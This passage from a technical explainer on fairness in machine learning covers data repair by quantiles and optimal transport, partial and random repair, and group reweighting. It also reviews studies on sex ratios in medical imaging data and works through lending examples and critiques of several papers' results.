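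Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, which can leave the features related differently in each group. Suppose income and debt rise together in group 1, while in group 0 people with high incomes have low debts. If each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, repair changes nothing, yet a model can still predict someone's group well from the two features together.

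### Going part of the way

Geometric repair moves each value a fraction r of the distance to its fully repaired value:

partly repaired value = (1 − r) × x + r × C⁻¹(Fₐ(x))

At r = 0.4, the man's score rises from 500 to 550 and the woman's falls from 750 to 700.

Combinatorial repair measures distance by counting positions in the list of values that occur in the data. If the recorded scores from 500 to 625 are 500, 510, 520, 600 and 625, moving the man halfway takes him to 520, whereas geometric repair takes him to 562.5. Combinatorial repair suits features such as number of children, where a value of 1.5 makes no sense, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Feldman and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that it makes the groups steadily harder to tell apart as r increases.

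The lending example shows what curve to expect from geometric repair. Suppose the bank's model sees only the credit score, repaired toward the midpoint of the two groups, and the bank chooses the cut-off with the fewest errors at each r:

| Repair amount r | Demographic parity gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 17.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 19.7% |

The first half of the repair adds 1.5 points of error and the second half adds 2.3, so the curve is convex, like the one from the tilt. To one decimal place, the resulting error rates are the lowest possible at these gaps. Once the two groups have the same distribution of scores, a single cut-off approves the same top share of each group, as does the most accurate classifier with equal selection rates. This result depends on a higher score meaning a better chance of repayment within each group, which is not guaranteed in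 real data with many features.

### The sweeps of 2014

Feldman and colleagues ran an early sweep of this kind on three datasets. The Ricci data cover 118 firefighters who took promotion exams that led to a US Supreme Court case, with race as the protected attribute. The German credit data cover 1,000 people with good or bad credit, with age, split at 25, as the protected attribute. The Adult data cover 48,842 people, with gender as the protected attribute. The researchers dropped categories without a natural order because they can't be ranked. They made 21 versions of each dataset: the original, ten with geometric repair and ten with combinatorial repair, with r rising from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

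They trained a linear support vector machine on the Adult and German credit datasets. It separates the two classes with a weighted sum of the features. They reported the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates among actual positives and actual negatives. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the positives are.

On Adult, full repair raised the balanced error only from about 26% to 28%. On German credit, the error rose from about 28% to 50%, so the fully repaired model was no better than guessing. Repair raised the disparate impact ratio from below 0.8 to above 0.8 on all three datasets. Some partly repaired versions overshot parity, with a ratio above 1. Geometric and combinatorial repair gave similar results throughout.

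The collapse on German credit needs an explanation, because full repair keeps people in order within their group and so need not destroy the information that predicts credit. Feldman and colleagues suspected the dataset was responsible, since other fairness methods also lost accuracy on it. The test set had only about 330 people. The Ricci curve is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had no independent record of who deserved promotion. They instead treated the results of applying the 70% pass mark to the unrepaired scores as correct. The error therefore starts at zero, and any change in who passes counts as a mistake.

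They also repaired Adult by gender and race together, treating non-white women, for example, as a separate group. The loss was close to the larger of the losses from repairing by gender alone and by race alone, rather than their sum. They attributed this partly to the dataset's size, which left enough people in each subgroup.

### Averaging whole distributions

Ranks do not extend easily to several features, because a person can be high on one and low on another. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) instead matches people across groups so that the total squared distance between matched people is as small as possible. The square root of the average squared distance under this matching is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups, W.

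The Wasserstein barycentre is an average of distributions based on this distance. The mean of some numbers is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them, and the barycentre is the distribution ν that minimizes

π₀ × W²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ × W²(μ₁, ν)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' feature distributions and π₀ and π₁ are their population shares. For one feature, the barycentre's value at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' values at that rank. If 60% of the test takers in the SAT example were women, the woman with 750 and the man with 500 would both receive 650.

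del Barrio and colleagues justified this target with a bound on the accuracy lost. They compared the best classifier on fully repaired data with the best classifier that sees the original features and the group. The increase in error is at most

2√2 × K × √(π₀ × W²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ × W²(μ₁, ν))

where K limits how quickly the probability of a positive label can change as the features change. The barycentre makes this bound as small as possible. But the bound is only a ceiling on the loss, so another target might lose less accuracy on a particular dataset.

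### An objection to geometric repair

The same paper argued against moving the groups gradually toward the barycentre. Suppose one group's values are spread evenly between 2 and 3, and the other's between −3 and −2. With equal weights, the barycentre is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. At r = 0.8, the first group's values lie between 0 and 1, and the second's between −1 and 0. The two ranges are much closer but still don't overlap, so anyone can tell a person's group from their value.

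As r increases in steps of 0.1, a classifier that approves everyone with a value above zero has a demographic parity gap of 1 at every step up to r = 0.8. The gap then falls to 0.5 at r = 0.9 and to 0 at r = 1.

The total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A classifier that uses only these features cannot have a demographic parity gap larger than this distance. In the example, the distance is the smaller of 1 and 5(1 − r), so the largest possible gap stays at 1 until r passes 0.8.

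del Barrio and colleagues proposed random repair instead. For each person they toss a biased coin, which gives the fully repaired value with probability r and leaves the original value with probability 1 − r. To see why this controls the distance, match each person in one group with their counterpart in the other, and use the same coin toss for both. With probability r they both receive the same repaired value. The two distributions can therefore differ for at most a share 1 − r of people, and the total variation distance is at most 1 − r.

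Random repair also makes the curve easy to predict for a fixed classifier, meaning one that the researchers do not retrain as r changes. A share 1 − r of people keep their original values and the rest have repaired ones, so

error at r = (1 − r) × error on original data + r × error on fully repaired data

The same argument applies to selection rates. Since both groups have the same selection rate after full repair, the gap at r is (1 − r) times the original gap. Error and gap both change in proportion to r, so the trade-off curve is a straight line between its two ends. If the researchers retrain the model at each step, the curve may not be straight.

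A straight line is a poor result when the best curve is convex, as it is in the lending example. If the bank keeps the cut-off it learned from the original scores, the gap is 0.102 and the error rate 18.0% halfway through random repair, compared with 0.106 and 17.5% halfway through geometric repair. The objection to geometric repair is weak here because the groups' scores overlap heavily from the start. Random repair can also give different decisions to two applicants from the same group with identical records, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

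### What happened on Adult

del Barrio and colleagues tested the methods on 29,825 records from Adult, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 27,325 unrepaired records. The models used age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. The researchers then repaired the other 2,500 records and applied the same two models to them. Because they did not retrain the models, this experiment shows how repaired inputs affect an existing classifier, and is not a full sweep.

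Full repair was harder in practice than in theory because the test set contained different numbers of men and women. Matching 4 people with 7, for example, means dividing some people among several partners. The researchers either gave each person one averaged value or replaced the person with weighted copies, one for each partner. They also tried repairing each feature separately.

| Full repair on Adult | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
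|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Features together, one value per person | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Features together, several copies per person | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The ratio is women's selection rate divided by men's. Only the weighted copies made the rates equal, and they also gave the lowest error after repair. Logistic regression lost almost no accuracy, while the random forest lost 3.7 points and nearly all its advantage over logistic regression. A forest can learn sharp rules about particular combinations of values, and this one was not trained on repaired values. Retraining might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

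For partial repair, the researchers reported the r needed to bring the confidence interval for the ratio to 0.8. With logistic regression, random repair reached this point at r = 0.3 with an error of 20.7%, and geometric repair at r = 0.55 with an error of 21.4%. With the random forest, both methods needed r = 0.5, and the error was 19.3% for random repair and 20.8% for geometric repair. Elsewhere in the paper, a level refers to the upper end of the 95% interval, so the estimated ratios may still have been below 0.8 at these values of r.

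The straight-line formula predicts an error of 20.7% for logistic regression at r = 0.3, which matches the reported figure. For the forest at r = 0.5, it predicts 18.6%, and the reported figure is 0.7 points higher. The coin tosses are unlikely to account for this difference, because the researchers averaged random repair over 100 runs. They do not explain it.

These results favour random repair, but part of its advantage may come from the weighted copies it used for everyone the coin selected. Geometric repair at r = 0.55 made more errors than full repair with copies at r = 1, so the way of matching people mattered. For the forest, geometric repair also gave better ratios at large r. A conference version appeared a year later as Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019), *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory*.

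More recent experiments suggest that the point where the curve ends at full repair (r = 1) also depends on how researchers compute the repair. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several methods. Those that work directly with the data points tended to come closer to equal selection rates but lose more accuracy, while those that train a neural network to move the points tended to keep accuracy but leave some of the gap in selection rates.

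*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) adds the option of moving labels along with features toward a common distribution, and tests it on Adult, COMPAS, law school and crime data. Moving the labels also makes the groups' base rates in the training data converge, so the sweep combines repair with the kind of change that the tilt makes. Its curve cannot show how much each contributed.

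### The best path for predicted scores

Moving straight toward the barycentre is the best possible strategy under a different measure of fairness. Xu and Strohmer (2023) proved this in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* for models that predict a number, such as a student's grade average. Their theorem is about moving the model's predictions, not its input features.

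They measure the loss L as the square root of the mean squared error that fairness adds to the best predictor's. They measure the disparity D by drawing two groups at random, in proportion to their size, and taking the root mean square of the Wasserstein distance between their predictions. If V is the value of L when the groups' predictions have exactly the same distribution and the added error is as small as possible, then every predictor satisfies

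L + D/√2 ≥ V

The two sides are equal only if each prediction lies the same fraction r of the way from the best prediction to its matched value in the barycentre. Along this path, L = rV and D = √2(1 − r)V, so the frontier is a straight line in L and D.

Suppose two groups of equal size have predicted grades with the same spread but means of 3.2 and 2.8. Full parity shifts every prediction by 0.2 to give both groups a mean of 3.0, so V = 0.2 and the mean squared error rises by 0.04. Moving halfway halves the disparity and raises the mean squared error by only 0.01, a quarter as much. The straight line therefore becomes a convex curve when plotted against mean squared error, which most studies report.

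This is consistent with the objection to geometric repair, because Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two groups are, while total variation distance measures how little they overlap. In the example with the evenly spread groups, the Wasserstein distance falls steadily from 5 to 1 as r goes from 0 to 0.8, while the total variation distance stays at 1. The distance between the groups might matter to a bank that quotes each borrower an interest rate, but a bank that approves everyone above a cut-off has to consider the overlap near that cut-off. The theorem does not cover that second bank's error rate or its gap in approvals.

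A similar result holds for a version of counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if they had belonged to another group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) relaxes this requirement by an amount α between 0 and 1, and proves that the best predictor moves a fraction 1 − √α of the way to a barycentre. At α = 0.25, for example, predictions move halfway.

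Xu and Strohmer also wanted a method that edits the data before training, so that it would work with any model. Their version only approximates the ideal path. It shifts and stretches each group's features until the groups have the same means, variances and correlations. This makes the distributions identical if the features are normally distributed. Otherwise, differences in shape remain. The method transforms the training labels in a similar way and moves features and labels by the same fraction r at each step, which they describe as giving an estimate of the true frontier.

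In one experiment, they predicted the grades of 20,454 law students, with white and non-white students as the two groups. They trained the models on 18,408 students and tested them on the other 2,046. For comparison, they used a method by Chzhen and colleagues that adjusts a trained model's predictions to their exact barycentre. At full parity, the two methods had similar errors and disparities. The approximate method was slightly better with linear regression and slightly worse with a neural network. It took 0.81 seconds of computing time on average, while the exact method took 6,366 seconds.

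This advantage is much smaller for a whole sweep with neural networks. Xu and Strohmer trained a new network at each of 50 steps, which took about 104 seconds per network, or around 5,200 seconds in total. The exact method took about 6,460 seconds including training, and once its matching is known, simple averages give the predictions at every intermediate step. Xu and Strohmer's own shift-and-stretch method is fast in both respects when applied to predictions instead of data. It then needs only one trained network, and it produced a smooth curve, whereas the retrained networks did not.

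### Repairing new applicants

A bank that repairs only its training data barely improves fairness, because real applicants' features still differ by group. In the lending example, a bank that trains on fully repaired scores learns the best cut-off for them, −0.24. Applying this cut-off to applicants' original scores gives a demographic parity gap of 0.200 and an error rate of 16.5%, compared with 0.205 and 15.9% without any repair.

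Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem by repairing each model's test data by the same amount as its training data. Repairing the test applicants' features then counts as part of the classifier, not as a change in the evaluation data. If a method also changes labels, as Xu and Strohmer's does, researchers need to measure error against the original labels.

The bank must know an applicant's group to repair their features, so the final decision depends on the group even though the model doesn't take it as an input. At r = 1 in the lending example, using a single cut-off on repaired scores is the same as requiring an original score of 0.15 from group 1 and −0.63 from group 0. This is why repair can close the gap with an error rate of 19.7%, while closing it without using the group at all results in an error rate of 49%. A law that forbids separate cut-offs may well forbid repair too.

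The bank also needs a stored rule for turning any new value into a repaired one. Feldman and colleagues' method requires the applicant's rank among earlier members of the group, and those ranks become outdated if the pool of applicants changes. del Barrio and colleagues matched the men and women in the test set with each other, which a bank cannot do if applicants arrive one at a time. The bank also cannot divide an applicant into weighted copies, although it could choose one of the copies at random.

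Matching people in a sample gives repaired values only for those people, so repairing a new applicant's values that fall between theirs requires interpolation. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends full repair with a smooth interpolation. Xu and Strohmer's shifts and stretches are simpler to use, because the same formula applies to any new value, including one outside the range of the training data. However, the groups' distributions may still differ in shape afterward, so the gap in approvals can remain above zero even at r = 1.

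## What happens when only each group's share of the training data changes?

Researchers can also change only how much each group counts in training, without altering any records, by collecting more records from one group or giving its records more weight. The distribution of features and labels within each group stays the same. At a mixture weight of m = 0.3, the smaller group makes up 30% of the total training weight, and at m = 0.5 both groups count equally.

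Changing each group's share of the training data matters when a single model must apply the same rule to groups that need different ones, or when a group has too few records for the model to learn its rule well. It has no effect when data are unlimited and a flexible model receives each person's group as an input.

### One cut-off for two groups

In the lending example, suppose the bank again sees only a credit score, so it has to use the same cut-off for everyone. Group 1 makes up 70% of applicants and has a base rate of 60%, while group 0 has a base rate of 30%. The best cut-off is −0.20 for group 1 alone and 0.42 for group 0 alone. Training on a mixture of the groups gives a compromise between these two cut-offs. The table shows how each cut-off performs on unaltered applicants.

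| Mixture weight m | Cut-off | Error, group 1 | Error, group 0 | Overall error | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 15.4% | 18.3% | 16.3% | 0.202 |
| 0.3 | −0.02 | 15.8% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 0.205 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 16.5% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 0.204 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 20.0% | 13.9% | 18.2% | 0.192 |

The sweep moves errors from group 0 to group 1. The two error rates are equal at m = 1/3, where the overall error is almost as low as it can be. For this bank, changing the shares can therefore even out error rates or raise worst-group accuracy (the accuracy in the group where the model does worst). But the demographic parity gap hardly changes, because group 0 has lower scores on average wherever the common cut-off lies. The opportunity gap is zero throughout, since repayers in both groups have the same distribution of scores.

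### How much a group's own records help

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law for the other problem, a shortage of records. If the training set has n records, of which n_g come from group g, the model's expected loss on that group is roughly

loss on group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term shrinks as the number of records from the group increases, and the second shrinks as the total number of records increases, whichever group they come from. The last term, δ_g, remains no matter how much data there is.

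If the bank trains a separate model for each group, other groups' records don't help, so τ_g is zero. If group makes no difference to the prediction and the model correctly ignores it, σ_g is zero and shares don't matter. Most cases lie between these two. Rolf and colleagues worked through a linear regression in which two groups share the same slopes for d features but have different intercepts. The expected squared error on group g is the noise variance multiplied by

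1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n

Everyone's records help estimate the slopes, but only the group's own records help estimate its intercept. With 1,000 records in total, raising a group's share from 1% to 10% cuts the middle term from 0.1 to 0.01. Raising the share to 50% cuts the term by only another 0.008, to 0.002.

The law also gives the shares that minimize the overall loss for a fixed total n. Let π_g be group g's share of the population. Only the first term depends on the shares, and at the best allocation, exchanging one record from one group for one from another makes no difference to the overall loss. This gives

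best share of group g = (π_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ (the sum of this expression over all groups)

Suppose the smaller group is 10% of the population, both groups have the same σ, and p = 1. The smaller group's best share of the training data is then √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9) = 25%. The table gives the part of the loss that depends on the shares, in units of σ²/n.

| Smaller group's share of training data | Smaller group's loss | Larger group's loss | Overall loss |
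|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a bank that cares only about overall loss should therefore collect more than a proportional share of its records from the smaller group. As that group's share rises to 25%, both the overall loss and the gap between the groups fall. Beyond 25%, a larger share keeps narrowing the gap but raises the overall loss, which at 50% is still no higher than with proportional shares. Rolf and colleagues proved that when σ is the same for every group, a group of below-average size should always get more than its population share. If σ is larger in the bigger group, the best share for the smaller one can be lower.

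### Share sweeps on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues also varied the shares of two groups in each of five datasets: animals and vehicles in photographs, older and younger patients with skin lesions, history and fantasy books in reviews, online students with more and less education, and men and women in the Adult dataset. They kept the training set the same size, moved the shares from one extreme to the other, and repeated each experiment ten times.

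The overall loss was nearly flat across the middle of the range, while the losses of individual groups sometimes changed a lot. It rose steeply only near the ends. For the photographs, this happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and for the skin lesions, when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Over much of the range, researchers can therefore shift errors from one group to another without raising the overall loss by much.

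The fitted laws differed greatly between datasets. For the photographs, a group's loss depended almost entirely on its own count, with an exponent p of about 0.5. Ten times as many animal photographs would cut the first term for animals to about a third. For women in Adult, p was 0.018, so ten times as many women would cut that term by about 4%. In the book, student and income data, total size had a larger fitted coefficient than the group's own count.

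These estimates vary too much between pilot samples for anyone to plan a dataset from them with much confidence. Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the law, and used it to choose each genre's share of a new training set. On average, these shares gave a lower loss in the worse-off genre than equal or proportional shares did, without raising the overall loss. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

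### Weighting the records one already has

Collecting more records from an underrepresented group is often impossible, so a bank may only be able to give more weight to the ones it has. This corrects the group's share of the training data but adds no information, so the model depends heavily on a few people. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) worked out how far the correction should go in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*.

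Asiaee and Aryan assume that the smaller group has a share s of the training data and a different share π of the target population, the people the model will serve. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of patients in the academic hospitals that supplied the data but 30% in the region that will use the model. They also assume that, within each group, features and labels have the same distribution in the training data and the target population. They argue that with limited data, the best adjusted training share m for the smaller group lies between s and π, although the obvious correction is to set m = π.

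The model minimizes m times the average loss in the smaller group plus 1 − m times the average loss in the larger group, plus a penalty that keeps its parameters small. Three sets of parameters matter in the derivation:

- θ* is best for the target population.
- θ_m is best for mixture weight m with unlimited data.
- θ̂ is what the model learns from the actual n_S records of the smaller group and n_L of the larger.

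Training with weight m instead of the target weight π moves the minimum from θ* to θ_m. The gradient of the target objective is zero at θ*. Changing the weight adds (m − π) times the difference between the two groups' gradients, so if that difference has size G at θ*, the new gradient there has size |m − π| × G. The penalty guarantees that the objective has a curvature of at least μ, so θ_m is at most |m − π| × G/μ from θ*.

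The distance from θ_m to θ̂ comes from limited data. Each record in the smaller group has weight m/n_S, and each record in the larger group has weight (1 − m)/n_L. The squares of these weights add up to

V = m²/n_S + (1 − m)²/n_L

By a standard stability argument, the expected squared distance is at most 4L²V/μ², where L bounds how quickly the loss can change with the parameters.

The squared distance from θ* to θ̂ is at most twice the sum of the two squared distances. If the curvature is never more than β, the excess loss is at most β/2 times the squared distance from θ*. Putting these together gives

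expected excess loss ≤ (βG²/μ²) × (m − π)² + (4βL²/μ²) × V

The paper's proof applies the last step to the distance between θ_m and θ̂, which leaves out a gradient term because θ_m does not minimize the target loss. Measuring from θ* instead fixes the proof. This doubles both of the paper's constants, so the best m stays the same.

To find it, note that V equals (1/n_S + 1/n_L) × (m − s)² + 1/n. The bound is therefore the sum of a parabola with its minimum at π, another with its minimum at s, and a constant. Its lowest point is

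best m = (1 − γ) × π + γ × s, where γ = b/(a + b)

Here a = βG²/μ² and b = (4βL²/μ²) × (1/n_S + 1/n_L). With more data, b falls and the best m approaches the target share. If the groups' gradients are equal at θ*, G is zero and the best m is the training share, so the bank should not reweight. The best m minimizes an upper bound, so the m with the lowest actual loss may be different.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the formula on simulated data with a training share of 0.1 and a target share of 0.5. Each training set had 2,000 records with 50 features, and the features predicted the label differently in the two groups, so a single logistic regression had to compromise. The loss was lowest at m of about 0.30, halfway between the two shares. These are the averages over 20 runs:

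| Weighting | m | Log loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.551 | 0.036 |
| Partial | 0.3 | 0.542 | 0.041 |
| Full | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.048 |

Log loss penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened. The curve has the predicted U shape, but the differences are small. The standard deviation across runs is about 0.04, so the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.009, which is as large as the advantage of partial weighting over none. If all three weightings used the same simulated data, comparing them run by run might show the advantage more clearly.

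Full correction reduces the effective sample size, 1/V, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same V. It falls from 2,000 with no reweighting to about 1,385 at m = 0.3 and 720 at m = 0.5.

### An apparent gain in accuracy

Asiaee and Aryan then tested the method on Adult, with women as the smaller group, and on COMPAS, with Black defendants as the smaller group. They removed records so that the smaller group's share of the training data was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and tested the models on equal numbers from both groups. They chose m by cross-validation, trying several values on records held back from training.

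With logistic regression at a training share of 0.1, partial weighting raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1% on Adult and from 65.2% to 66.8% on COMPAS. With boosted decision trees on Adult, accuracy was 83.5% without weighting, 84.0% with full weighting and 84.2% with partial weighting. At a training share of 0.3, the gains from partial weighting with logistic regression shrank to 0.2 points on Adult and 0.5 points on COMPAS. Partial and full weighting differed by only about 0.1 points at that share, well within the variation between runs.

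Full weighting became risky when there were very few women. In a set of 500 training records with 1% women, it gave an average accuracy of 81.3% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 82.1% and 0.6 points for no weighting and 82.3% and 0.5 points for partial weighting. In a set of 200 records, a 1% share is two women. At m = 0.5, each carries a quarter of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 8. Partial weighting did no better than no weighting in this smaller set.

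The researchers are mainly concerned that such imbalances distort comparisons between fairness methods. A model trained on the wrong mixture has a higher loss than necessary in the target population. A fairness penalty may happen to correct part of this excess loss and so appear to improve accuracy. The penalized model's loss minus the ordinary model's loss equals the unavoidable loss from requiring fairness, plus the penalized model's own estimation error, minus the ordinary model's excess loss over the best possible model. If the last term is larger than the other two combined, the penalized model has the lower loss.

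They demonstrated this on the Adult dataset with 1,000 training records, 5% of them from women. Ordinary training gave 74.8% accuracy. Adding a demographic parity penalty raised this to 76.2%, an apparent gain of 1.4 points. But partial weighting without the penalty gave 77.5%, so the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 points relative to this better baseline.

The argument is sound, but the demonstration depends on a baseline that doesn't fit the paper's other results. In another table, ordinary training on 1,000 Adult records, only 1% of them from women, reaches 82.3% accuracy on the same balanced target. That is 7.5 points above the baseline, despite the worse imbalance. Even with 200 records, ordinary training reaches 81.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and until someone does, the 1.4-point gain is weak evidence that this artefact is large in practice.

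Two of the reported accuracies are lower than a trivial model would achieve, which raises further doubts. About 30% of men and 11% of women in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be right about 79% of the time on the balanced test set, with a parity gap of zero. Asiaee and Aryan report 74.8% for the baseline and 78.5% for partial weighting with a parity penalty at a training share of 0.1. They describe the 4.6-point fall from 83.1% to 78.5% as "the true price of demographic parity on this data", but a well-chosen model with equal selection rates should be at least as accurate as one that predicts a low income for everyone.

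### Sex ratios in medical data

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest experiments on group shares, because researchers can vary the sex ratio while keeping the number of images fixed. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They kept the number of images of each disease the same across training sets and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

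Models trained only on one sex did worse on the other. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with balanced data. But models trained on balanced data did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone, so balancing the data helped the underrepresented sex with no detectable loss for the other. Performance on a group improved as its share rose to one half and then levelled off, roughly as expected from a scaling law with diminishing returns.

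Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias ...?*, repeated the analysis on the same two collections of X-rays, NIH and CheXpert, with training sets that were 0%, 50% and 100% women. They used only one image per patient because some patients had more than a hundred. The share of women again affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but often did not determine which sex had the better results. In the NIH data, models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, they detected it better in women at every ratio tested.

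A physical difference between the sexes should have produced the same pattern in both collections. Weng and colleagues tested one possible physical cause, that breast tissue obscures the lungs, by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They also trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, and large gaps appeared only when they tested on NIH images. This suggests that the cause is in the NIH test data, such as wrong labels or differences in who was X-rayed, which changing the training shares cannot fix.

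Results for other conditions are just as mixed. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024) compared sex-balanced with unbalanced training data. Balancing lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 76.0% for heart failure but raised it from 85.7% to 87.7% for coronary artery disease. For coronary artery disease, the share of women's cases that the models missed also fell, from 24.9% to 4.8%. The balanced heart failure set had more records than the unbalanced one (272 compared with 209), so that comparison changed the amount of data as well as each sex's share of it.

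In *Evaluating the impact of sex bias on AI models in musculoskeletal ultrasound* (2025), models for knee scans did worse when trained only on men than when trained only on women or on both. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (2026) found that a ten-to-one sex ratio in either direction slightly but significantly raised the errors of models of normal brain anatomy. Errors tended to be lower for the overrepresented sex.

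### Predicting when shares will matter

Training on every mix takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know in advance which groups need balancing. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and continued training them on 11 mixes, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Their data included chest X-rays, images of skin lesions and online comments, and they divided each dataset into groups in many ways, such as by age, sex or type of image.

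For some groups, changing their share of the training data made no difference. A model for chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether all or none of its new training images came from them. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any images from that source. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Groups that were rare in the original training data, groups on which the model did badly, and groups with few positive cases often gained nothing from a larger share.

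A better predictor was how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image or text before making a decision. For example, a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even should represent a red 3 and a green 3 alike, because colour is irrelevant to the task. But its representation has to depend on which digit the image shows, so low and high digits end up further apart than red and green ones. Alloula and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when they varied the share of red digits, but accuracy on digits below 5 dropped sharply as the share of those digits fell.

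They supported this with a theorem. Take people with the same label, and let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two groups' representations. If two models use the same representation and differ only in the group mix of the data used to train the final layer, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

This bound, as stated for ordinary accuracy, does not hold in general, and the lending example is a counterexample. The credit score has the same distribution in both groups among repayers, and also among defaulters, so ε is zero. But moving m from 0 to 1 raises the overall error by 1.9 points and group 1's error by 4.6 points. The bound fails because the groups have different base rates, and a new mix changes the base rate that the model learns. It does hold when the groups have equal base rates, and also for balanced accuracy, the average of the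 accuracy among positives and among negatives, which Alloula and colleagues used in their experiments.

In those experiments, groups with more distinct representations were consistently more sensitive to their share of the training data. When the researchers retrained whole networks rather than only the last layer, the correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Training a model to represent the groups more alike cut the separation by about 13% and the sensitivity from 0.01 to 0, but the sensitivity was already so small that this test provides little evidence about whether separation causes it.

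The most practical test used two large existing models trained on more than a million X-rays. In these models, groups defined by the angle or procedure of the X-ray differed more than groups defined by age, ethnicity or sex. As predicted, balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by angle or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore improve accuracy more by collecting varied types of image than by matching the numbers of men and women. It would still need to check each group's results, since broad categories such as white and non-white can hide differences within them.

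### Choosing the weight for a fairness measure

Equal shares are not necessarily the fairness-optimal end of a sweep. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) uses a method called BADR to search for the group weights that minimize a chosen fairness measure. An inner step trains the model for a given set of weights, and an outer step adjusts the weights to make the trained model fairer.

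An advantage of changing only the group weights is that, under mild conditions, minimizing a weighted sum of the groups' average training losses gives a model on the frontier between those losses. If the losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, varying m from 0 to 1 also reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, every model on that frontier. Reweighting groups and labels together, as Kamiran and Calders did, can produce a model that is not on the frontier.

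The frontier concerns losses, but a gap in approval rates or true positive rates can behave quite differently along it. Tanji and colleagues plotted several fairness measures against the weight given to one of two groups. Some curves had more than one low point, and the weight with the smallest gap was never one of the standard choices. A researcher who tests only a few weights can easily miss that weight.

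They then compared standard choices on 102 datasets drawn from American census surveys, with sex as the protected attribute. They used a measure of individual fairness, which compares the model's outputs for similar people in different groups:

| Group weights | Test accuracy | Test unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| "Uniform" | 0.7637 | 0.3432 |
| "Balanced" | 0.7634 | 0.3470 |
| Chosen by BADR | 0.7628 | 0.2947 |

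Balanced weights gave very slightly less fair results than uniform weights in the first experiment, but very slightly fairer results in a second, which used demographic parity on four regression datasets. BADR reduced unfairness in both experiments. It lowered classification accuracy by less than 0.1 points but raised the typical prediction error in the regression tasks by about 2%.

These results are weaker evidence against balancing than they may seem. The paper describes uniform sampling as training without group weights, but its formula gives every group's average loss the same weight, which is what most researchers mean by balancing. Its "balanced" method multiplies those averages by weights inversely proportional to group size, so if the groups were 70% and 30% of the data, the smaller one would get 70% of the weight (m = 0.7). The census data also contain roughly equal numbers of men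 and women, so the two methods would give similar weights whether the paper's description or its formula is correct. The experiment does show that changing the weights can make a model fairer with little loss of accuracy, if the weights are found by searching for ones that suit the fairness measure.

### Balancing data for pretrained models

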